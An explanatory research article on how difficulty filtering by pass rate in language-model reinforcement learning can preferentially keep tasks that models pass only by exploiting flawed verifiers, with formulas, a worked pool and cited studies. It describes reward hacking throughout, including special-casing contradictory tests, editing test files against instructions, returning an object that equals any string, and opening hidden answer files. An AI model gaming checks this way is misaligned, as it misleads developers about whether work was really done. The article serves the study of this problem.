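# How difficulty filtering can preferentially retain exploitable training tasks

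## What a pass-rate filter measures, and what it cannot see

In reinforcement learning, a stage of language model training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before training, many developers run a model on each task several times and discard the tasks it always or never passes, a practice usually called difficulty filtering. This saves a lot of computation, but it can also favour defective tasks that the model cannot solve as intended but can sometimes pass by gaming the scoring program. These tasks produce a mix of passes and failures, so they look usefully difficult and the filter keeps them.

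*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding problems so that the tests contradicted the instructions. One problem asks for a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test accepts only three, so no correct function can pass. A model that can read the tests can still pass by returning 3 for exactly those inputs and computing the count correctly for all others. Zhong and colleagues call this special-casing. They built the tasks to measure cheating and told the models to put the instructions above the tests, so that any pass would be a violation.

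Suppose this task ends up in a training pool and a developer runs a model on it eight times (the counts are invented for illustration). Six attempts follow the instructions and fail, while the two that add the special case pass. The developer's log shows two passes in eight, and a typical filter keeps the task as moderately hard. A sound but rather difficult problem could easily have the same pass rate, so the rate gives no reason for suspicion.

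### Rollouts, verifiers and pass rates

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task. The verifier is the automatic check that passes or fails each rollout. It may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a known answer, or a second model acting as judge. The pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that the verifier accepts, for whatever reason, and a pass-rate filter keeps or drops a task according to its measured pass rate. The reference model is the model that produces the rollouts for this measurement. It may or may not be the policy, which is the model being trained.

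The words "whatever the reason" matter a good deal. An accepted rollout that does what the task asks is a legitimate pass, and an accepted rollout that does not is an exploit pass. (The word "exploit" implies nothing about motive. A model that sincerely trusts the tests over the instructions produces exploit passes too.) Every pass is one or the other, so the pass rate p is a sum:

p = ℓ + e

The legitimate pass rate ℓ is the share of all rollouts that pass legitimately, and e is the share that pass through an exploit. In the counting example, ℓ = 0 and e = 0.25. A sound problem that the model solves legitimately a quarter of the time has ℓ = 0.25 and e = 0. The filter's only input is p, which is 0.25 for both.

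### Why developers filter

Many current training methods are group-relative, meaning they sample a group of rollouts on each task and credit each rollout with its reward minus the group's average. If every rollout passes or every one fails, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If two of eight pass, the passes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25, so the policy does learn something, though in the counting example it learns the special case.

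Uniform groups are common enough to make this a serious problem. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, screened a large pool of software-repair tasks with four rollouts each. The reference model failed all four attempts on 72.7 percent of the tasks and solved 13.4 percent every time, leaving about one in seven with mixed results. They then trained a different model on several pools of 951 tasks, from the same starting point each time. Training on tasks with mixed results raised the average solve rate on held-out problems to 67.1 percent, while training on a random sample from the unscreened pool left it unchanged. The case for filtering is therefore strong, and Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, describe removing tasks with zero or saturated pass rates as routine.

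### Two-sided and one-sided filters

A two-sided filter sets a minimum and a maximum pass rate. The loosest version requires at least one pass and at least one failure. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a paper on training research agents, applies this version before each stage of training, keeping questions with one to seven correct answers in eight rollouts. Other developers set a lower maximum. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks for teaching small models to work through databases and files. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far stronger model than the ones in training, eight times on each candidate task at each of four database sizes. They kept a task only if its pass rate was strictly between 0 and 0.8 at every size, which means one to six passes in eight. This rule removed 35 of 250 candidates. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, uses a range of 0.1 to 0.8, which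 also means one to six passes. A pass rate of two in eight satisfies all of these rules.

A one-sided filter requires only that some capable model pass the task at least once in k attempts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a model to generate synthetic tasks, such as planning a trip under complicated budget rules, and kept the 4,417 with a non-zero pass@100, meaning at least one pass in 100 attempts. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generated command-line tasks, gave OpenAI's o3 model 16 attempts at each, and discarded roughly half of them because o3 failed every time. Among the remaining tasks, o3 passed about half on all 16 attempts. A two-sided filter would have discarded those too if o3 had been the model being trained, but the models in training were much weaker.

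A one-sided filter mostly serves to show that a task is possible. Gandhi and colleagues explicitly assume that the filter removes impossible or underspecified tasks and confirms that strong models can do the rest. This holds only if the verifier is sound. If it isn't, a pass shows only that the agent reached some final state that satisfies the tests, and more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to appear. Their pipeline requires the final tests to fail before the agent has done anything, which rules out tasks that pass with no work, and it hides those tests from the agent, which makes special-casing difficult. A test that checks too little could still accept wrong work.

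DeepSeek-AI's synthetic tasks had a different safeguard, since each came with a solution that its verifier accepted. A model wrote both the solution and the verifier, and revised either one until they agreed. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a task is impossible to pass, but it doesn't show that the verifier tests what the instructions ask for.

Some difficulty filters do not require a pass. For its search tasks, DeepSeek-AI kept a question only if the reference answer was verified as correct and every candidate answer from several model configurations was wrong. Under that rule, a successful exploit would remove the task.

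### Five kinds of task

For a given model, it helps to sort tasks by which sorts of pass they can produce.

| Kind of task | Legitimate passes (ℓ) | Exploit passes (e) | Pass rate it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, with a sound verifier | Some | None | Anywhere above 0, depending on difficulty |
| Solvable, but also exploitable | Some | Some | Higher than the legitimate pass rate |
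| Valid, but beyond the model | None | None | 0 |
| Broken and unpassable | None | None | 0 |
| Exploit-only | None | Some | Above 0, depending on how often the model finds and uses the exploit |

A filter that requires at least one pass separates tasks by whether they were ever passed, while a developer would prefer to separate sound tasks from defective ones. The filter removes valid tasks that are too hard along with the broken ones. It also keeps exploit-only tasks, provided that the exploit works often enough to produce a pass and, under a two-sided rule, not so often that the task looks easy.

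Tasks can have a pass rate of zero for different reasons. *HybridResearcher* (2026), another paper on research agents, describes its never-solved tasks as "too hard or unsolvable", and *LiteResearcher* calls its own impossible or excessively noisy. The reason hardly matters for avoiding wasted rollouts, since the policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail.

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found 125 tasks that no agent had passed in an ordinary run. For 78 of these, the reference solution passed and the audit found no disqualifying defect, so the tasks may simply be hard. Another 14 had a reference solution that failed, 8 suffered mainly from infrastructure failures, and 4 could be passed only by bypassing the verifier. The records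 were not enough to classify the remaining 21. Two tasks show how much the reasons for a zero pass rate can differ. On one, agents failed 33 times, typically after producing hundreds of thousands of tokens of work, although the reference solution passed. On the other, all 18 attempts crashed before any real work began.

A pass-rate filter based on those ordinary runs would have dropped the 4 tasks that only a bypass could pass. Such a task enters the band only if the reference model uses the exploit at least occasionally. The "exploit-only" label in the table therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Until some rollout finds the exploit, the task has a pass rate of zero, like tasks that are broken or too difficult.

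Above zero, the pass rate is not much more help in diagnosing defects. The same audit covers 555 submissions that did not enter the benchmark, and gives mean pass rates for several of the main reasons for rejection:

- too easy: 0.64
- hackable verifier: 0.41
- broken or nondeterministic: 0.18
- ambiguous or underspecified: 0.17
- too hard, or with a verifier fitted too closely to one solution: 0.10

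The average pass rate for tasks with hackable verifiers, 0.41, falls inside every two-sided band described above. This doesn't establish the typical pass rate of an exploit-only task, because the average could come from a mixture of very high and very low rates, and the category doesn't separate tasks that have an honest solution from tasks that don't. A language model also assigned the reasons in a single pass, based on the review threads. The figures do support the more modest claim that a middling pass rate doesn't guarantee a sound verifier.

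Some developers therefore screen tasks for soundness as well as difficulty, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) both describe.

### Impossible for anyone, or only for this model

The phrase "cannot be solved as intended" covers two situations. No model can honestly pass the counting task with the altered test, because its verifier rejects every correct solution. Other tasks have a correct solution that a given model never finds. If that model sometimes passes by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, the task is exploit-only for that model but merely exploitable for a stronger model that can find the correct solution.

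The experiment by Tian and colleagues shows both situations with the same tasks. They assembled fifteen professional tasks, such as costing a bill of materials, some of them taken or adapted from an existing benchmark, SkillsBench. The correct answers depend on in-house rules in a separate document. Some of these rules are arbitrary, such as a baseline denominator of 235 when 240 would be just as reasonable. Without the document, Claude Opus 4.8 passed none of 75 rollouts. When the missing rule is arbitrary, even a more capable model could pass only by a lucky guess. With the document, Opus passed 51 of 75, so most of the tasks had become solvable. Qwen3.6-Plus, running in different agent software, passed only 17 of 75 with the document. Its failures on tasks that Opus could solve reflect the limits of one model in one setup.

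Pass rates depend heavily on the setup. On two of the tasks, Qwen failed all five of its rollouts as an agent, but when Tian and colleagues put the rules and data directly into a conversation, with no files to find or tools to operate, it answered correctly in all 20 trials. A zero pass rate on a valid task can therefore mean little more than that the task was beyond this model in this software with this budget.

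A long run of failures is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on training models to write formal specifications for programs, compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on each of 43 test problems. After training, it solved 33 of those problems within 256 attempts each. These are passes according to the verifier, so the comparison assumes that they are legitimate. Difficulty depends on both the task and the model, and the Beam report accordingly defines it as "difficulty for training a particular model".

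An exploit-only task can have the same pass rate whether it is impossible for anyone or only too hard for the model. If the task is impossible, every reward the policy earns comes from an exploit. If it is only too hard for the model, the policy may solve it honestly later in training, but by then it may already have learned the exploit. The two kinds of task also need different checks. Running the reference solution, written by the task's author, through the verifier would immediately expose the altered counting test, because a correct function fails it. A task that is too hard for the reference model and has an exploitable verifier would pass this check.

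## Why exploit-only tasks survive the filter

### Two routes to a pass

Let s be the chance that a single rollout passes a task legitimately, and let g be the chance that a rollout which would otherwise fail passes by an exploit. The task's true pass rate is then

p = s + (1 − s)g

A fraction s of the rollouts pass legitimately, and a fraction g of the remainder pass anyway. The measured share ℓ estimates s, and e estimates (1 − s)g. In the counting problem with the altered test, s is zero and two of eight rollouts passed, so g is probably about 0.25.

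The same formula applies outside coding. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a difficulty filter that compares the pass rates of a weak and a strong model on each question. The paper traces one odd pattern in these rates to wrong reference answers, and suggests that the weak model had memorised the same errors earlier in its training. When the reference answer is wrong, a correct answer fails, so s = 0 and g is the chance that the model gives that same wrong answer.

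Educational testing has a similar formula. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a standard model in which each question has a guessing parameter c, the chance that someone answers correctly even when the question is much too hard for them. The overall chance of a correct answer is c + (1 − c)P, where P rises with ability. Replacing c with g and P with s gives g + (1 − g)s, which equals s + g − sg. However, c depends only on the question, whereas g also depends on the model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that a stronger attacking model could exploit more than twice as many tasks in the same sample.

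Researchers can measure both routes when they build the exploit themselves. *SimHack* (2026) uses medium and hard programming problems on which a solution earns full reward by passing either the real tests or a weaker check. Before any training, the model attempts each problem 256 or 1,024 times, depending on the environment, which gives a rate for each route on each problem. In one of the two environments, the weaker check runs only the examples printed in the problem statement, and a solution counts as a hack only if it passes all of those examples and none of the other tests. An algorithm that fits the examples but misses some edge cases is recorded as "other". It is still an accepted rollout that does not do what the task asks, so the recorded hack rate is somewhat lower than (1 − s)g.

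### The chance of surviving

Suppose the reference model makes n independent rollouts on a task. They all pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The loosest two-sided filter requires at least one pass and one failure, so its retention probability, the chance that the task survives, is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A one-sided filter requires only a pass, so the retention probability is

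1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two-sided formula is well known in this literature because it also gives the probability that a group of training rollouts will contain both passes and failures, which group-relative methods need. This probability is highest at p = 0.5. With eight rollouts, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts it at 0.992 for p = 0.5 and 0.337 for p = 0.05 or 0.95. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) notes that it stays above one half from about p = 0.08 to p = 0.92, and describes the shape as "a wide ridge with two thin boundary layers". A task can therefore survive the filter with a pass rate far from 50 percent. With eight rollouts, an exploit that works one time in ten gives an otherwise impossible task a 57 percent chance of surviving.

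Both formulas depend on s and g only through p, as does the usual theoretical argument for preferring tasks of middling difficulty. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the distance between the initial policy and the best policy for a given task. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and they use it to measure how much a model can learn from the task. An exploit-only task with g = 0.5 gets the highest possible value. The verifier's reward determines which policy is best, so on that task a better policy is one that exploits more often.

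If s = 0, then p = g, so a task with g = 0 never survives either kind of filter. Every surviving task that the reference model cannot solve legitimately is therefore exploitable. This holds for any number of rollouts and any band that excludes a pass rate of zero. How common exploit-only tasks are among the survivors depends on what else is in the pool.

### A worked pool

A filter runs eight rollouts on each task in a hypothetical pool of 10,000 and keeps those with at least one pass and one failure. The tasks that the reference model cannot pass include broken tasks and valid ones that are too hard for it.

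| Kind of task | Before | True pass rate | Chance of surviving | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 0.98 | 14.9% | 746 |
| Moderate | 2,000 | 0.40 | 98.3% | 1,965 |
| Unpassable | 2,700 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Exploit-only | 300 | 0.25 | 90.0% | 270 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | | 29.8% | 2,981 |

Exploit-only tasks make up 3 percent of the pool before filtering and about 9 percent after, because the filter removes only a tenth of them but 70 percent of the pool as a whole.

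The filter also does much of what the developer wanted. It reduces the share of tasks that the reference model has no legitimate way to pass from 30 percent (3,000 of 10,000) to 9 percent. A policy trained on the filtered pool therefore wastes far fewer rollouts on such tasks, but all those that remain offer a reward for exploiting the verifier.

The share of exploit-only tasks after filtering depends on the filter. Some developers use a narrower band of one to six passes in eight, which keeps only about 52 of the easy tasks but still keeps 270 exploit-only ones, raising the exploit-only share to 12 percent. A one-sided filter keeps practically all the easy tasks, so the share rises only from 3 to 3.7 percent. In this pool, most of the concentration comes from removing easy tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

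The numbers in the pool are invented, but the arithmetic gives a limit that developers can calculate for their own data:

share after = share before × (retention of exploit-only tasks ÷ average retention)

No task can survive more than 100 percent of the time, so the share can grow by at most a factor of one divided by the average retention, which is just the fraction of the pool that the filter kept. Some of the filters already described give very different limits:

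- Du and colleagues found mixed results on only about 14 percent of their software-repair tasks, so keeping just those could multiply the exploit-only share by up to seven. With their four rollouts per task and g = 0.25, the factor would be nearly five.
- Gandhi and colleagues discarded about half of their generated command-line tasks, which could at most double the share.
- Li and colleagues removed 35 of 250 candidates in *ProgAgent*, so the share could grow by at most a factor of 1.16.

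These figures are upper limits on the factor by which filtering can multiply the share of exploit-only tasks. Filtering can't raise that share much unless it discards a lot of the pool. The figures don't show that any of the three pools contained such a task.

### When the share falls instead

The exploit-only share rises only if exploit-only tasks survive more often than the pool's average task. Whether they do depends largely on g.

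If g is 0.01 in the worked pool, only about 23 of the 300 exploit-only tasks survive, and their share falls from 3 percent to about 0.8 percent. If g is 0.99, the two-sided filter also leaves about 23, because most of the tasks look too easy. The other 9,700 tasks survive about 28 percent of the time on average, and an exploit-only task has a higher survival rate when g is between roughly 0.04 and 0.96. That range is wide, but real exploits may fall outside it.

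The one-sided filter keeps so much of the pool that the exploit-only share rises only when g exceeds about 0.15. But it has no upper limit, so a task with an exploit that always works is certain to survive.

The Terminal-Bench 3 audit by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found some direct evidence of exploits at the low end, in the 4 bypass-only tasks that no ordinary run had passed. The benchmark's records also include 4,668 trials that prompted an agent to pass by any available route, which can reveal exploits that ordinary runs don't use. The count of 4 is a minimum because the audit put any task with a failing reference solution in a separate category, even if it was also exploitable.

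Variation in g also matters. Suppose half of the 300 exploit-only tasks have g = 0.01 and the other half have g = 0.49. The average is still 0.25, but only about 160 survive, and they make up 5.6 percent of the filtered set instead of 9. The reason is that the two-sided retention curve bends downwards. Moving a task from 0.25 to 0.49 raises its chance of surviving only slightly, while moving one from 0.25 to 0.01 removes nearly all of it. *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, gives a formula for averaging the curve over a continuous spread of pass rates. Putting an average pass rate directly into the retention formula generally overestimates survival. For the rejected Terminal-Bench 3 tasks with hackable verifiers, the average of 0.41 therefore implies only that at most 98 percent would survive eight rollouts.

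### More attempts admit rarer exploits

Developers who use one-sided filters differ greatly in how many attempts they give the reference model at each task. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes a filter that gave GPT-5.4 two attempts, Gandhi and colleagues gave o3 sixteen, and DeepSeek-AI allowed a hundred. The table shows how often an exploit-only task would survive for various values of g.

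| g | 2 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 63.4% |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| 0.25 | 43.8% | 90.0% | 99.0% | almost 100% |

An exploit that works once in a hundred attempts is unlikely to turn up in eight attempts but likely to turn up in a hundred. Developers still have a good reason to allow more attempts, because a valid task that the model solves legitimately once in a hundred attempts survives the filter at the same rates. Reducing the number of attempts therefore removes both kinds of task.

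Even after many attempts, the exploit-only share can be below its starting point. If g = 0.01, a one-sided filter with 100 attempts keeps about 190 of the 300 exploit-only tasks in the worked pool and essentially all 7,000 easy and moderate ones. The exploit-only share is then 2.6 percent, slightly lower than before filtering. With unlimited attempts, the filter would remove only the 2,700 unpassable tasks, and the share would be 4.1 percent for any g above zero.

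With a two-sided filter, the effect of extra rollouts depends on how the developer sets the limits. TSBPO shows that an extra rollout never lowers the chance of a mixed result, so if one failure is enough to keep a task, extra rollouts keep more easy tasks. At 100 rollouts, a task with a pass rate of 0.98 survives 87 percent of the time, and the exploit-only share in the worked pool (with g back at 0.25) falls from 9 percent to about 4.5 percent. If the developer instead fixes the band at pass rates of 0.1 to 0.8, extra rollouts mostly make the measurement more accurate. The filter then removes the easy tasks but keeps the exploit-only tasks, because their true pass rate of 0.25 is inside the band, and the exploit-only share approaches 13 percent.

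Some developers filter throughout training instead of once beforehand. Bae and colleagues measure pass rates for each training batch, so a question filtered out of one batch can enter a later one. Under the loosest two-sided rule with eight rollouts, an exploit-only task with g = 0.01 would have a 7.7 percent chance of entering each time it is sampled, but a 55 percent chance of entering at least once if sampled ten times, even if g never changed. A stricter minimum would keep out nearly all exploits that rare. For example, Bae and colleagues' example band of 0.25 to 0.75 requires at least four passes in their 16 rollouts.

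### Solvable tasks that are also exploitable

So far the tasks have been either sound or impossible to solve legitimately, but many defective tasks are likely to be neither. If a task has some legitimate solutions and some exploits, the share of its passes that come from exploits is

(1 − s)g ÷ p

When two tasks have the same flaw, with g = 0.2 for both, exploits account for a larger share of the passes on the harder one. If the model succeeds legitimately on the easier task half the time, then out of 100 rollouts, 50 pass legitimately and 10 of the other 50 pass by an exploit, so exploits account for 17 percent of the passes. If it succeeds legitimately on the harder task only 5 percent of the time, 5 rollouts pass legitimately and 19 of the other 95 pass by an exploit, so exploits account for 79 percent. The pass rates are 0.60 and 0.24, which would put both tasks inside a typical band.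 Most of the reward on the harder task therefore comes from exploits, even though the task is not exploit-only.

The flaw also changes which tasks survive. Without an exploit, a task with s = 0.01 survives eight rollouts less than 8 percent of the time. With g = 0.2, its pass rate is about 0.21 and it survives about 85 percent of the time. The effect reverses for easy tasks. If s = 0.7, an exploit with g = 0.5 raises the pass rate to 0.85, which is above the maximum that some developers set. *PATS* (2026), another paper on training agents, derives the slope of the two-sided retention curve, which is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it. Making a task more exploitable therefore improves its chance of surviving only until its pass rate reaches 0.5. Tasks with few legitimate passes benefit most.

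Coding experiments show a similar pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of varying ability write many solutions to each problem in two coding benchmarks. They then ran the solutions that passed the benchmarks' original tests against much more thorough ones. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the thorough tests more often. The formula predicts this if g stays the same while s falls, although g could also be higher for weaker models. The effect came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so g evidently varies a lot between tasks.

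Repeated attempts don't improve the mix, because the number of rollouts does not appear in the formula for the exploit share. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about resampling, which cannot reduce the chance that an accepted solution is wrong. In mathematics, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning. They found that pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts passes, was more susceptible to these cases than other measures were. A one-sided filter uses the same criterion. (Whether a right answer with a bad derivation is an exploit pass depends on whether the task asks for the derivation or only the answer.)

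The comparison between the two tasks assumed that g stays at 0.2 however hard the task is, which may be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put five models into three puzzle games with built-in exploits and varied the difficulty of each game over five levels. For most of the models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. This could happen even if g stayed the same, because on harder tasks more attempts would fail without an exploit. With g fixed at 0.2, the total rate of exploit passes, (1 − s)g, goes from 10 percent at s = 0.5 to 19 percent at s = 0.05. A hack rate that more than doubled would need another explanation, such as models resorting to exploits more readily when they are stuck. If g does rise with difficulty, exploits would account for more than 79 percent of the passes on the harder task.

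### A precedent in supervised learning

A related problem occurs in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Training can be sped up by selecting the examples with the highest loss, where the model's prediction is furthest from the label. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) randomly switched each label with 10 percent probability, and found that selection by loss picked far more of the corrupted examples than uniform sampling did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, selection by loss reached a final accuracy of 28 percent, against 85 percent for uniform sampling. Their own method, which reached 91 percent, subtracts the loss of a second model trained on separate data, and this mostly cancels out unpredictable errors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) had already concluded, in *When does loss-based prioritization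 fail?*, that a measure of difficulty needs to separate noise from examples that are hard for other reasons. A pass-rate band is considerably safer than selection by loss because it discards the hardest tasks. If an answer key is wrong and the model never gives the key's answer, the pass rate is zero and the filter drops the question. A question with a wrong key gets through only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, which the verifier then rewards.

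### What the argument assumes

The claim that a pass-rate filter raises the exploit-only share rests on four premises:

1. The filter's only information about a task is how many rollouts passed.
2. The pool contains tasks that the reference model cannot solve legitimately but can pass by an exploit.
3. The reference model uses those exploits often enough for the tasks to survive, and under a two-sided filter not so often that they look easy.
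4. Enough of the other tasks have pass rates near 0 (or near 1, for a two-sided filter) that the average task is less likely to survive than an exploit-only one.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The premise about the filter's information is true by definition, though a developer who also inspects the passing rollouts has more information. The other three are empirical and could hold for some task pools but not others.

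The premise about the rest of the pool is the best supported of these. It clearly holds for Du and colleagues' software-repair pool, and there would be little reason to filter by difficulty if tasks with uniform results were rare. Much less is known about how often models use the exploits available in ordinary training tasks. In the worked pool, lowering that rate, g, from 0.25 to 0.01 turns a threefold increase in the share of exploit-only tasks into a large decrease. No one appears to have published a count of exploit-only tasks in the same pool before and after a pass-rate filter, so the rise from 3 to 9 percent illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of its size.

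The equation for p fits any observed ℓ and e (with ℓ below 1), because setting g to e ÷ (1 − ℓ) always satisfies it. The comparison of the two tasks with g = 0.2 also assumes that g is a fixed property of a flaw. A model that notices a shortcut early may take it even on problems it could have solved, in which case s understates the model's ability because it measures only what the model did.

The retention formulas also assume that rollouts are independent and have a constant chance of passing. *PATS* warns that real environments violate these assumptions, and Duncun and colleagues point out that they fail when every rollout on a web task reads the same page. Rollouts that share a source of randomness tend to pass or fail together, so mixed results are less common than the two-sided formula predicts. This would change the survival rates of both sound and exploit-only tasks, and could raise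 or lower the exploit-only share. The conclusion about tasks that the reference model cannot solve legitimately would still hold, because some rollout must exploit such a task for it to survive a filter that requires at least one pass.

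## Evidence that unsolvable tasks get passed, and that exploitable tasks are passed more often

A pass-rate filter can concentrate exploit-only tasks only if the pool contains some and the reference model sometimes passes them. Most of the evidence on both conditions comes from research on other questions, such as how often models cheat or which benchmark tasks are broken. The figures are useful here, but few of them measure exactly these conditions.

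### Tests that no honest solution can pass

ImpossibleBench provides the most direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter existing tests in two ways. A one-off alteration changes a single expected value, as in the counting problem. A conflicting alteration repeats a check with a different expected value, so the same input must give two different results. They made both versions of 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming, and of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a real bug in an open-source project.

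An alteration can accidentally leave a task solvable. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the original fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and dropped any task where either passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to run, so its problems were not checked this way.

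GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The models could read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times with feedback. The prompt included an instruction to stop if they found a flawed test.

Whether these passes would count in training depends on how the models got them. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files, against instructions. A training pipeline that restores the original tests before scoring would fail those attempts. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, some of which would still pass with the original tests restored. On one task, GPT-5 satisfied two contradictory checks by returning an object that compares as equal to any string.

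The rates also changed a lot with the setup:

| Change in the setup | Altered tasks | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: above 85% to 33% |
| Looser prompt instead of a strict one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 66%; Claude Opus 4.1: 50% to 55% |
| Permission to stop and flag the task for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
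| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% to 38% |
| Tests hidden from the model | SWE-bench | Falls close to zero |

Permission to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

A training task that only asks for an implementation is closer to the loose prompts than to the strict one, so the headline figures may understate how often models would pass such tasks in training. But this kind of exploit should be rare in training pools where the tests are hidden, as they are for Gandhi and colleagues' command-line tasks.

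Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 ImpossibleBench samples each, and the four models passed between 78 and 100 percent. The prompt affects pass rates too much to infer a trend from GPT-5's 76 percent, but models newer than those from 2025 clearly still special-case contradictory tests. The same four models exploited at most 2 percent of samples from EvilGenie, another benchmark for this sort of cheating, so a model may exploit one kind of flaw nearly every time and another almost never.

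### Rates across tasks and rates on one task

These figures are all shares of tasks, but a filter uses the pass rate on each task. GPT-5's 54 percent could mean that it passes every conflicting SWE-bench task about half the time, or that it always passes 54 percent of them and never passes the rest. With eight rollouts per task, the loosest two-sided filter would keep 99 percent of the tasks in the first case and none in the second.

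If a model passes all 100 impossible samples, most of them probably have a pass rate near 1, and a two-sided filter would discard them as too easy. Even if every task had a pass rate of 0.78, the lowest rate Roth and colleagues found, a filter that keeps tasks passed one to six times in eight attempts would retain only about 55 percent of them. Contradictory tests that the model can read may therefore be a bigger problem for one-sided filters, which have no upper limit on pass rate.

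Settling this question would require repeated attempts by one model at the same task, under ordinary instructions, with each pass labelled as legitimate or not, and some existing data come close to this.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, released repeated attempts at 331 command-line tasks that they had already confirmed to be hackable. Three models made 6,289 attempts, an average of between six and seven per model on each task. Of these, 58 percent were exploit passes, 19 percent were legitimate passes, and 23 percent earned no reward. These results suggest that many hackable tasks are passed on some attempts and failed on others, though pooled totals can't prove this, as with GPT-5's 54 percent. Anyone could calculate pass rates for individual tasks from the released attempts, but those rates would probably be higher than under ordinary conditions, because the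 prompt told the agents to look for ways around the verifier.

An experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* better shows what models do unprompted. Models played Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word, and could open a file containing the answer. The experiment had six levels of concealment. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many decoys. Five models each made 30 attempts at every level.

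Two of the models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other. If opening the file guaranteed a win and nothing else did, a two-sided filter based on either model would probably reject the game at all six levels, as too easy at one and impossible at the rest. It could still keep the game at a harder level, since no uses in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The other models opened the file steadily less often as it became harder to find, so their rate must have been intermediate at some levels. Models can therefore differ in how consistently they use the same exploit.

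These rates measure how often models opened a file, not how often they passed. In the paper's wider comparison of games, reading a planted solution reliably raised the win rate, but some planted bugs helped much less, perhaps because the models didn't see how to use them to win. Wordle can also be solved without an exploit, so the experiment measures how often models use an available exploit but doesn't show how often they would pass a task that can only be passed with one.

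### Whether harder tasks attract more exploits

The evidence is mixed on whether models use exploits more on harder tasks. If they do, a filter that favours hard but passable tasks is more likely to retain exploitable ones.

As noted earlier, hack rates mostly rose with difficulty in the three games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Across the five difficulty levels, Wordle went from six allowed guesses to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle from five random moves to fifty. Models could cheat in each game by using a hidden solution file or a bug in the source code. In Wordle, the bug filled out any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. Each model played only ten games at each level, so a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 points, and the general pattern is more reliable than any single result.

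Roth and colleagues found the same trend on 89 command-line tasks with planted solutions, where agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks. They classed tasks as harder when models took longer to solve them legitimately, and put tasks that no model had solved in the hardest class.

In contrast, ImpossibleBench found that a model was more likely to pass the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut on a hard task may require understanding a large codebase.

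The effort each exploit takes probably explains much of the disagreement. Opening a file with the answer takes the same effort whether the puzzle needs five moves or fifty, but special-casing a test gets harder as the project gets more complicated. The studies also measure slightly different things. The hack rate in the games can rise even if g stays the same, whereas the pass rate of an impossible task is g. When the exploit is special-casing tests, g falls as the original task gets harder.

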